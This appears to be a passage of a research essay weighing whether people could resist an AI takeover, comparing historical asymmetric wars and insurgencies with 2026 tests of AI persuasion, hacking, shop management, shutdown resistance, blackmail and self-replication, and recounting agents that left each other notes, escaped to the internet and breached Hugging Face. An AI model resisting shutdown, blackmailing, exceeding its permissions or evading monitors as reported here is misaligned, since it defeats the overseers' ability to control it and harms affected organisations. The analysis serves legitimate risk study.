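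The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration drew on an older example, the disappearance of large animals after humans arrived. In a 2004 review of the fossil evidence, Anthony Barnosky and colleagues counted more than 150 genera of animals heavier than 44 kg that were alive 50,000 years ago. At least 97 of them had died out by 10,000 years ago. The climate was also changing, and scientists still dispute how much of the loss people caused.

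The extinction of many large prehistoric animals is the closest thing in history to a contest between species of very different intelligence. Human hunters with stone-tipped spears killed the animals faster than they could breed, without planning to wipe them out or needing their consent or labour. This fits the worry that an AI system could destroy people without hating them. Africa lost the smallest share of its large animals, possibly because the animals there had evolved alongside humans and learned to avoid them.

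But mammoths, unlike people, couldn't recognize that they had an opponent, sabotage spears or warn mammoths elsewhere. The extinctions also took thousands of years, and many small, fast-breeding animals thrived. This history supports the claim that a more intelligent species can eliminate others without trying, but it is much weaker evidence that such a victory would be quick.

Soldiers have also failed to defeat animals. In late 1932, about 20,000 emus moved onto wheat farms around Campion in Western Australia, and the government sent soldiers under Major G. P. W. Meredith with two machine guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition. The birds scattered into small groups and ran out of range. When the soldiers fixed a gun to a truck, the ride was too rough for anyone to aim. They withdrew after about a week, came back, and stopped for good in December. Meredith claimed 986 kills, about 5% of the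 birds, at about ten rounds per kill.

The government later refused to send the soldiers again and instead paid a bounty for each dead emu. In six months of 1934, people claimed 57,034 bounties. Scattering had protected the birds from two machine guns, but it didn't protect them from thousands of people with rifles who were paid to kill them. Emus survived mainly because Australia wanted to protect its wheat and had no interest in wiping them out. Anyone who hopes humans would survive in the same way is assuming that an AI system's aims toward them would be similarly limited.

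### Strong armies that lost

People can understand an enemy's plans, and they have often refused to submit to states far more powerful than their own. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft, in *How the Weak Win Wars*, a book from 2005, examined 200 such wars between 1800 and 2003. He measured a side's power by multiplying the size of its armed forces by its population, and halved the result for the stronger side because great powers have commitments elsewhere. A war counted as asymmetric if

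(strong side's forces × population) / 2 ≥ 5 × (weak side's forces × population)

In the Vietnam War, for example, the United States had 2.5 million people under arms to North Vietnam's 256,000, and a population of 194 million to North Vietnam's 19 million. The ratio comes to about 50 to 1.

The stronger side won 71.5% of the wars, but its success rate fell in every half-century.

| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side |
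|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 48.8% |

In an earlier article with the same title as the book, Arreguín-Toft (2001) explains that he counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. The weaker side therefore won outright less often than the table seems to imply. His method is still reasonable for a forecast about whether resistance fails, because people who fight an attacker to a stalemate have not lost control of their future.

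He attributes the upsets to strategy. A direct approach tries to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually by attacking its army. An indirect approach tries to break the enemy's will. Guerrillas do this by raiding soldiers and avoiding battles, and strong states have done it by bombing or murdering civilians, which he calls barbarism. The stronger side should win quickly when both sides take the same approach, because nothing offsets its advantage. If they take opposite approaches, the war should drag on until the stronger side's public or elite gives up.

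The results fit this prediction. The stronger side won 76.8% of same-approach wars but only 36.4% of opposite-approach wars. In the article, same-approach wars lasted 2.7 years on average and opposite-approach wars 4.9 years. But the evidence on opposite-approach wars is limited. There were only 22 of them, compared with 151 same-approach wars, according to counts that the French Ministry of Defence (2013) reproduces in a reading note on the book. The weaker side won 14 of the 22, and with so few cases, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 80%.

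Strategy also accounts for less of the historical trend than Arreguín-Toft suggests. Opposite-approach wars rose from 5.9% of the total in the first half of the nineteenth century to 22.2% in the second half of the twentieth. If the success rate within each type had stayed constant, that shift would have lowered the stronger side's overall success rate by six or seven percentage points. The rate fell by 39 points, so something else must have changed as well.

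### Resistance that relies on the enemy's restraint

Guerrillas need somewhere to hide and a population that feeds and informs them. They also leave their families, farms and towns in the enemy's hands, so Arreguín-Toft argues that their strategy works only against an enemy that spares them. In 1900, after the British captured the first of the Boer capitals in South Africa, the Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to fight on as guerrillas. Their confidence in British decency helped persuade them to continue. The British then put Boer civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, and the Boers lost the war.

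A stronger party can defeat people who resist it by destroying the terrain that protects them. Russia took nearly 30 years to defeat the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus, who ambushed its columns in the beech forests of Chechnya and then disappeared. The Russians eventually cut down the forests. By 1859 they could bring up heavy guns to destroy the mountain strongholds, and resistance soon collapsed.

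The Vietnamese victory over the United States is a weak basis for expecting people to beat a hostile AI system. The American public had a lot of influence over whether the war continued and comparatively little to lose by ending it. The political scientist Andrew Mack's theory is that strong states lose small wars because their opponents' survival is at stake and their own isn't. An AI system that expected people to delete it if it failed would have as much at stake as they did, and it wouldn't have to answer to a public tired of the conflict.

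An advanced AI might still have reasons for restraint. If it needed human engineers to run power stations, it couldn't treat a rebellious city as the Russians treated the forest. Repression also has a mixed record. *Qualitative Comparative Analysis of 30 Insurgencies, 1978-2008* (Paul, Clarke and Grill, 2012) found that governments that use it tend to win phases of a conflict but not the conflict as a whole.

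### Tanks that can't ask for directions

Lyall and Wilson's *Rage Against the Machines* (2009) looked only at guerrilla wars and found an even sharper change. It covered 286 insurgencies that ended between 1800 and 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Great powers defeated the insurgents in nearly 81% of cases before the First World War and 40% afterwards. Other states' success rate fell from 80% to 33%, so the decline wasn't limited to empires that had lost the will to fight. A compromise counts as a failure for the government in these figures.

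Lyall and Wilson argue that mechanisation made armies worse at defeating insurgents. Until the First World War, soldiers bought, demanded or stole their food from local people. This was often brutal, but they spoke to villagers every day and learned who supported whom. A mechanised army brings its fuel and spare parts from home and travels in armoured vehicles, so it learns much less. As a result, it often punishes the wrong people, and some of them join the insurgents.

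In wars after 1917, having an army in the most mechanised group rather than the least was associated with a 50% lower chance of government victory. The estimated reductions were larger when insurgents had both foreign aid and a refuge across a border (87%) and when the government was a foreign occupier (59%). These estimates are rough. The plausible range for mechanisation runs from 7% to 89%, and the range for outside help goes above 100%, which is impossible for a fall in a probability. Raw national power improved a state's chances before 1918, but Lyall and Wilson found no reliable effect afterwards. Mountainous terrain made no clear difference in either period.

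Later work qualifies or disputes the explanation based on vehicles. Ryan Van Wie and Jacob Walden compared American and British units in Iraq, and argue that how commanders use their forces must be considered alongside their equipment. MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, disputes the explanation more fundamentally. According to START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, he found that governments were especially likely to lose colonial wars after 1918. He thinks this was probably because colonial rule had lost its legitimacy around the world.

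These two explanations have different implications for AI. An army run by AI systems would be extremely mechanised, but it needn't lack information. It could read messages, follow phones and recognise faces on cameras, so it might know a city better than any nineteenth-century garrison did. People could give up their phones, but that would make it harder to organise. If Lyall and Wilson are right, AI could let stronger parties win as often as they did in the nineteenth century. If MacDonald is right, the outcome depends more on whether an AI system would need people to regard its rule as legitimate, which it probably would if it relied on human allies.

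### When the AI system is the rebel

All of this assumes that the AI system is the stronger side. By Arreguín-Toft's measure it might not be for a long time, since it would begin with no population and few or no armed forces. Cortés's Spaniards would also count as the weaker side by that measure. An AI system hiding on rented servers, with some human helpers and a whole civilisation looking for it, resembles an insurgent group more than an empire, so the relevant historical comparison is with the weaker side in past conflicts.

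*How Insurgencies End*, by Connable and Libicki, examined 89 insurgencies. It is a study from RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US military. According to Feral Jundi, a blog about private security, governments won 28 of the conflicts (38% of the 73 that had ended), insurgents won 26 (36%), 19 had mixed results and 16 were still going on. By these figures, a rebel group that survives long enough to kill a thousand people has a reasonable chance of getting at least part of what it wants.

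RAND's *How Insurgencies End; Key Indicators, Tipping Points, and Strategy* (2010) reports that the typical insurgency lasted about ten years and that the government's chances rose slightly with time. Arreguín-Toft thinks delay helps the weak, which seems to contradict this, but both findings can hold if the effect of delay depends on whether the stronger side can leave. A foreign army can go home when it gets tired, whereas a government fighting in its own capital usually can't. A conflict between humanity and an AI system would be more like a civil war in this respect, because neither side would have anywhere else to go.

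RAND also found that insurgents usually lost once a foreign state withdrew its support. The Strategist's *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context* summarises a later RAND study, which found that in every government victory, the government's forces adapted, the government and its troops were visibly committed, and they cut the insurgents' supply of money, fighters and equipment. These three conditions were never all present when insurgents won. Desertions, defections and civilians willing to inform on the rebels were signs that a war was nearing its turning point.

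An AI system's supplies would be computing hardware, electricity, money and human helpers, and people control nearly all of these at present. A state that sheltered the system would be as important to it as a sponsor is to a guerrilla army. But a human insurgent group can't copy its best commander a thousand times, and it doesn't become several times more capable in a year. If an AI system does both, a government would be wrong to expect ten years to learn from its mistakes.

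### Refusing without fighting

People can refuse to cooperate without taking up arms. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government or end an occupation. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. They argue that this is because far more people will join a strike or a march than a guerrilla army. Soldiers, police officers and officials become reluctant to follow orders when a movement is large enough to include their relatives and friends.

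Critics, including the political scientist Alexei Anisin, object that the data leave out relevant campaigns and that many movements classed as nonviolent also rioted or fought the police. In addition, people may choose peaceful protest when a regime already looks weak, and take up arms when they see no other chance. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that a guerrilla movement would double its chances of success by putting down its weapons.

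The advantage of large peaceful movements has also shrunk. Chenoweth reported in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2020 that nonviolent revolutions had succeeded about 65% of the time in the 1990s, but less than 34% of the time since 2010, compared with 8% for violent ones since 2010. The average campaign's peak participation had fallen from 2.7% of the population to 1.3%, and movements had come to rely more on street demonstrations than on strikes. Governments had also learned to divide and discredit their opponents without massacres that bring more people onto the streets.

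Nonviolent resistance has worked by getting people inside the regime to stop doing their jobs, so it would be much less effective against AI systems that could do those jobs themselves. It could still matter earlier, while an AI system depended on technicians and officials who might refuse to help it.

### Four differences between the cases

Four features of each conflict help explain its outcome: how far the attacker was willing to go, whether it needed anything from the people or animals it attacked, how long the conflict lasted, and whether the defenders had outside help.

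| Conflict | Attacker's use of force | Attacker's need for cooperation | Length | Outside help for defenders | Who prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aztec Mexico, 1519–21 | Massacres and a siege | High (allies, labour, tribute) | 2 years | None; neighbours joined the attackers | Attackers |
| Large animals | Unlimited but unplanned | None | Thousands of years | None | Humans |
| Emus, 1932 | Unrestrained but on a small scale | None | About 5 weeks | None | Emus |
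| Chechnya and the Caucasus, 1830–59 | Nearly unlimited by the end | Low | 29 years | Little | Attackers |
| Vietnam, 1965–73 | Heavy but limited | High (a South Vietnamese state that people would support) | 8 years | Large (Soviet Union and China) | Defenders |

Vietnam is the only conflict here in which the defenders had much outside help, and the only war between people here that the defenders won. These few hand-picked conflicts prove nothing on their own, but outside help also played a large role in Lyall and Wilson's much larger sample. Humanity as a whole would have no friendly neighboring state. The nearest equivalent would be AI systems that stayed on its side, or a rival developer whose systems had different goals.

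A stronger party's need for cooperation doesn't reliably protect the people who resist it. Cortés needed help from a great many local people, but he got it from the Aztecs' enemies. This dependence protects a population only if its members refuse together. An AI system that needed 10,000 technicians out of several billion people would be in a much stronger position than an occupier who needed a whole country to keep working.

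The historical cases differ most from the forecasts in speed. Even the fall of Tenochtitlan took two years, and the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the city once before losing it. Only one conflict in the table ended within weeks, and in that one the attackers gave up. If an AI takeover took years, people would have time to adapt, as Japan did and as the North Vietnamese did when they moved from pitched battles towards guerrilla war. If it took days, these wars would be a poor guide to how defenders respond.

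### Which cases should count?

A forecast based on this history depends heavily on which reference class the forecaster chooses. The table illustrates this with Carlsmith's six-step estimate. It replaces his 40% for the fifth step, the disempowerment of humanity, with the stronger side's historical success rate and keeps his other five figures unchanged.

| Cases treated as comparable | Success rate used at step five | Total risk |
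|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric wars, 1800–49 | 88% | 11% |
| All asymmetric wars, 1800–2003 | 72% | 9% |
| Asymmetric wars, 1950–99 | 49% | 6% |
| Great powers against insurgents since the First World War | 40% | 5% |
| All asymmetric wars, with AI as the weaker side | 29% | 4% |

The total in the top row is nearly three times the total in the bottom row, even when people agree about AI itself. A person could defend any of these classes. Someone who expects AI systems to ignore the norms that restrained armies after 1945 has a reason to use the early nineteenth century, while someone who expects them to depend on a resentful human workforce has a reason to use modern insurgencies.

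None of these rates measures quite the right event, however. Carlsmith's step requires the permanent defeat of nearly everyone, while a state in these data needed to win only one war in one place. Its victory also didn't have to last, and many of the colonies conquered in the nineteenth century were independent countries by 1970. If an AI system had to win five separate wars, each with an 88% chance of success, it would win all five about 53% of the time, and it would win ten out of ten about 28% of the time. These figures hold only if the wars are independent, but one conquest often makes the next easier. After he took Tenochtitlan, Cortés sent armies of native allies against neighbouring peoples.

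The data also leave out people who gave in without a fight. Arreguín-Toft counts a war only if the weaker side resisted hard enough to cause about 1,000 battle deaths a year, and weaker parties are more likely to resist that hard when they think they have a chance. Lyall and Wilson suspect that their own list misses nineteenth-century rebels whom states destroyed so completely that few records remain. Both gaps make stronger parties look less successful than they were.

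It is better to ask which features of past conflicts produced their results, and then estimate whether an AI conflict would share them, than to pick the war that looks most similar. The wars since 1918 would be a fair guide if the AI system needed people for a decade, had human allies with their own interests and faced rival AI systems. They would justify a good deal of doubt that it would win easily. No human war closely resembles a conflict with a system that needed nothing from people and could act within days. The nearest precedent would then be the large animals, but a forecaster who used it would be relying mostly on the prior argument about what such a system could do.

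## How do today's AI systems do against human opposition in experiments?

Researchers can already test part of what an advanced AI system could do. They have tested AI systems on persuading strangers, breaking into computer networks, running a shop and continuing to work after being told to shut down. Some of the results are impressive, but in many of these tests nobody was opposing the AI. A system that can hack into an unguarded network may still be unable to beat a person who is trying to stop it.

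### Changing strangers' minds

Several takeover stories depend on an AI system persuading people to act for it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, funded the work and employs several of the researchers.

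In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table compares each group's effect on the ratings with the effect of a chat about a non-political topic.

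| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved only slightly afterwards, and the improvement could have been due to chance.

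AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted its effect, and false claims worked about as well as true ones, since participants could hardly tell them apart. These results are bad news for public debate, but they give little support to the idea that AI has found words that nobody can resist. Limiting how much AI can write and how fast may be a simple defence, at least against these models.

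In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

Of the participants who opposed the policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. But no opponent was present to answer the AI's claims, and participants had little to lose by changing their minds. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was the effect of the AI or the humans on donations.

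An AI system that needed a technician to keep a secret for six months would therefore have to keep persuading them. But a few recruits of the kind Karnofsky imagines might be enough, so it wouldn't need to persuade the average person. An experiment about policy opinions and a £1 bonus can't show how many people would make a sacrifice or break the law for an AI system.

### Breaking into networks that nobody was guarding

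AISI also builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and tells AI models to break into them. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

| Reported | Network | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 3 of 10 |
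| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 12 of 12 |

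The improvement between April and May could be partly luck, because each result comes from only ten attempts. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from about 26% to 88%. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, is a further reason to think the improvement was real.

The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI therefore concluded only that Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once given network access. In May, AISI repeated that its evidence didn't show how models would perform against defended company systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*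 (2026).

### A hardened network

AISI spent five months working with SpecterOps, a security firm, to build Zero Energy, a range meant to be harder than earlier ones. It represents a company doing sensitive commercial research and, unlike the earlier ranges, contains no deliberate weakness for the model to find. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that experts at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

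Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every run that they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved the best result on The Last Ones in July, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, but it failed at Zero Energy every time. AISI's stronger security therefore stopped GPT-5.6 Sol but not the model that OpenAI released in September.

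This counts as a victory over one kind of human opposition, because skilled people designed the network to keep intruders out. But they did all their work before the attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the computers ran automatic protection, but no security team, human or AI, watched the network or responded. A setup mistake also made the test easier than AISI intended, because it let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside, though they still had no passwords. In addition, AISI had switched off one of the standard Windows protections, and OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were not active.

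AISI still calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" in a post quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. A bigger budget, better supporting software or human guidance could make the models more effective. The NCSC's Peter Haigh thinks the newest models could possibly, and perhaps probably, break into some British company networks on their own. But he also said the results were no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

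Speed may matter a great deal against such a team. Suppose defenders have a 10% chance of noticing and removing the intruder in each hour of an attack. An attack that takes n hours then has a 0.9ⁿ chance of finishing before the intruder is removed.

| Length of attack | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|
| 42.6 hours (GPT-6 Astra's median) | 1% |
| 15.4 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra's median) | 20% |
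| 5.3 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run) | 57% |

The 10% figure is hypothetical, and the real one could be much higher for a model that doesn't try to avoid detection. The example shows why the two Astra models could perform very differently against live defenders even though both solved the unguarded version every time. According to Diario TI, Haigh expects attacks like these to be detectable, but detection helps only if defenders react in time.

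There is some evidence that AI models are improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at breaking in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, compares GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, against 85%. On evasion it scored 52%, against 51%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. This is compatible with the Zero Energy result, because "hardened" isn't a fixed standard and Zero Energy had the gaps that AISI lists.

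### Adding defenders who respond

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how much an active defender helps. It ran an AI attacker against the same simulated networks twice, first without defenders and then with AI defenders that strengthened the machines, looked for intruders and responded during the attack.

On two networks, one with six machines and one with thirty, the attacker went from capturing every target to capturing none when it faced the most effective defence. On a military intelligence network, it took over all 16 machines without a defender present and none with one. On a company network, which was harder to protect, the attacker still got in, but it progressed at about a third of the speed and compromised 45% fewer machines.

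These are large effects, and they support Buterin's argument that takeover scenarios must include defenders who also have AI, but they don't show that defenders would keep winning. The six-machine and thirty-machine tests lasted only an hour. The most effective defences also depended on access that an attacker didn't have. One type of defender, for instance, had full control of every machine from the start. Most of the researchers work for companies that sell security technology or training exercises, so it would be useful for independent researchers to repeat the tests.

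The quality of the defender's decisions also mattered. On the company network, a smaller AI model detected the attacker ten times faster than the leading model did, but it failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. Every defender in these experiments was an AI system, so the results are weak evidence of how human security staff would have done.

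### Customers who wanted free tungsten

The most persistent human opposition in any of these experiments came from office workers seeking bargains. In early 2025, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs put the AI model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers by message. Staff immediately tried to make it misbehave.

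Claudius refused to supply harmful items, but it was a very poor negotiator, and the shop lost money. Employees talked it into discount codes, then used those codes to argue for lower prices on other things. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave one away. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, it agreed, announced an end to the discounts, and brought them back within days. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks worth about $15.

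A second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, with better tools for tracking costs and customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the business mostly stopped having loss-making weeks and expanded to New York and London. Anthropic gives much of the credit to a simple procedure that made the model check prices and delivery times before answering customers.

Anthropic also appointed a second AI system as the shop's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The chief executive ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, so it had many of the same weaknesses.

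Customers kept winning in the second phase. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a department had voted on a name for the chief executive. Claudius believed this and soon announced that a staff member had been elected to run the business, so the project's human overseers had to take back control. Anthropic later let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the shop, and they also found ways to get things for free.

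Project Vend is the clearest case here of people deliberately opposing an AI system over many months, and the people mostly got what they wanted. It had no comparison group, though, and a human shopkeeper facing hundreds of mischievous engineers might have lost money too. The models it used are also well behind those of late 2026. More importantly, Anthropic suspects that Claudius gave in because its training had made it eager to help. A misaligned system might not have that weakness, so people's success in persuading Claudius to give them a tungsten cube doesn't show that they could talk a hostile AI out of a takeover.

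### Instructions to shut down

Shutdown experiments test whether AI systems would act against people in the first place. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple problems to solve and told them partway through that their computer would shut down before they finished. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, 2026) reports that some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly told not to, while others behaved quite differently. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* lists Google's Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4 among the models that resisted.

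Researchers disagree about what this means. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, summarises the main objection in a published account of a one-week project to repeat the experiment. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the models had received conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, and that this explains the behaviour better than a desire to survive. When they made clear that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied.

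A commenter on Palisade's post *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* offered a related explanation. Developers train these models on tasks that a computer grades, so a model may treat a shutdown as one more obstacle to a good grade. If so, telling the model clearly that its grade depends on following the user's wishes should stop it from resisting.

Palisade's results are hard to explain by unclear wording alone, since some models interfered with shutdown despite an explicit instruction to allow it. But the wording did make a large difference. Models were also less likely to obey when the instruction was among the developer's standing instructions than when it came from the user, which surprised the researchers. Neither unclear wording nor a drive to complete the task is a completely reassuring explanation. People can't reliably turn off a system that keeps itself running, even if it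 does so only to finish some maths problems. But if task completion is the cause, the behaviour should be easier to train away than a general goal of survival, and there is less reason to expect it to turn into long-term planning against humans.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* placed 16 models from several developers in a fictional company, where they handled email. The models learned that an executive planned to replace them and found evidence that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

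The scenario was artificial, as Anthropic acknowledged. It left the models few other ways to avoid replacement and put the incriminating message directly in front of them. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those in which it stated that it was a test. This may be because models behave worse when they think the stakes are real, or because the runs in which a model became suspicious differed in some other way. Anthropic has since published research on how it reduced this kind of behaviour in its models.

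Both experiments measured whether AI systems would try to act against human wishes, not whether an attempt would succeed. In Palisade's test, the opponent was an automatic process, with no engineer who might notice the interference and shut the system down. In Anthropic's, the executive was fictional, so there was no one to refuse the demand, confess to his wife or call the IT department. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about whether human resistance would fail.

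In September 2026, AISI reported a newer example of AI systems going beyond what people asked for. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, Astra did this in 29.2% of runs and the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%.

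### Could an AI system copy itself and stay running?

The forecasters' best crux was whether an evaluator would conclude by 2030 that AI models can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation in the wild. AISI's 2025 benchmark RepliBench, by Sid Black and colleagues, tests replication in four parts: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, models' success rate on its replication tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025.

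AISI cautioned that success on these simplified tasks doesn't mean that a model could replicate under real conditions. One reason is that the model would have to complete every stage. If it had a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four 13% of the time (0.6^4). Ten independent attempts would give it a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. But real attempts wouldn't be independent if a failure got a bank account blocked or made a cloud provider suspicious, and the tests don't include anyone who learns from the model's failures.

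The hacking results since then have strengthened the case for the first ability. A model that can take control of a hardened network can probably also find machines to run on, although the target at Zero Energy was one administrator's password data, not a working copy of anything. A model would still have difficulty stealing its own weights if its developer guards them, but anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. According to Help Net Security, Haigh expects open models to match Astra's hacking abilities during 2027, so replication may become a practical question for open-weight models first.

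Evidence on acquiring resources is thinner. In Project Vend, an AI shopkeeper made a modest profit, but in a friendly office where people stocked the shelves and helped it recover from its mistakes. AI systems are clearly better at breaking into computers, another way to get resources, than at running a shop, though a stolen machine is useful only until its owner takes it back.

The evidence is weakest for evading deactivation, the ability that most directly involves human resistance. In Palisade's experiments, models interfered with a shutdown on a computer they already controlled. Outside an experiment, a system would have to keep running while its developer, cloud companies and perhaps the police looked for it, and none of these experiments included such a search. Irregular's flat scores on evasion give some reason to doubt that systems will soon have this ability, though the scores come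 from two models by one developer.

A skeptic could therefore accept every result here and still answer no to the forecasters' question as of December 2026, but would have less reason to be confident about 2030. AISI's experts expected the Zero Energy simulation to remain unsolved beyond 2026, but AI solved it the first time they used it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to run the next version from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. A test of the whole question would also need a security team that could disconnect machines, an AI system that had to pay for its own servers, and enough time for both sides to learn from their mistakes.

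## What happened when AI agents ran into real defenders in 2026?

Between January and July 2026, AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked real organisations without being asked to. The testers had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to find out the most the models could do. These incidents weren't planned as contests between AI and people, but they involved real companies and security staff, so they help answer questions that simulations leave open, such as how soon anyone notices an attack and what makes the agents stop.

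### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to see what its agents were doing before they reached Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the behaviour began in May, when some agents in training received tasks they couldn't complete, for example because a file was missing. They began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software. By May 26 agents had used that service to reach the internet, and at about the same time an OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden access.

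On June 26, agents in a hacking test took administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders correctly traced the activity to the test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents continued for another week until they overloaded the service, which went down on July 4. This time responders discovered the takeover, took the service offline, cancelled the agents' passwords and blocked the routes they had used. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. On July 8, agents found a new way to exchange messages and reached the public internet again.

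The repair therefore lasted about a day after the tests restarted. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. On June 27, OpenAI's staff noticed but let the agents continue, whereas forecasts of takeover often treat noticing and resisting as a single step.

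### A weekend at Hugging Face

On Saturday, July 11, the agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's machines for the first time, and in under 13 hours they had administrator access to several groups of machines.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with detecting the break-in. A language model that the company uses to sort security alerts connected several signals that together pointed to an intrusion. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on Monday, July 13. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 of the agents' actions and estimates that they were inside its systems for roughly two and a half days. Two days is a quick response compared with the other cases, but the agents needed only half a day. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one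 reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

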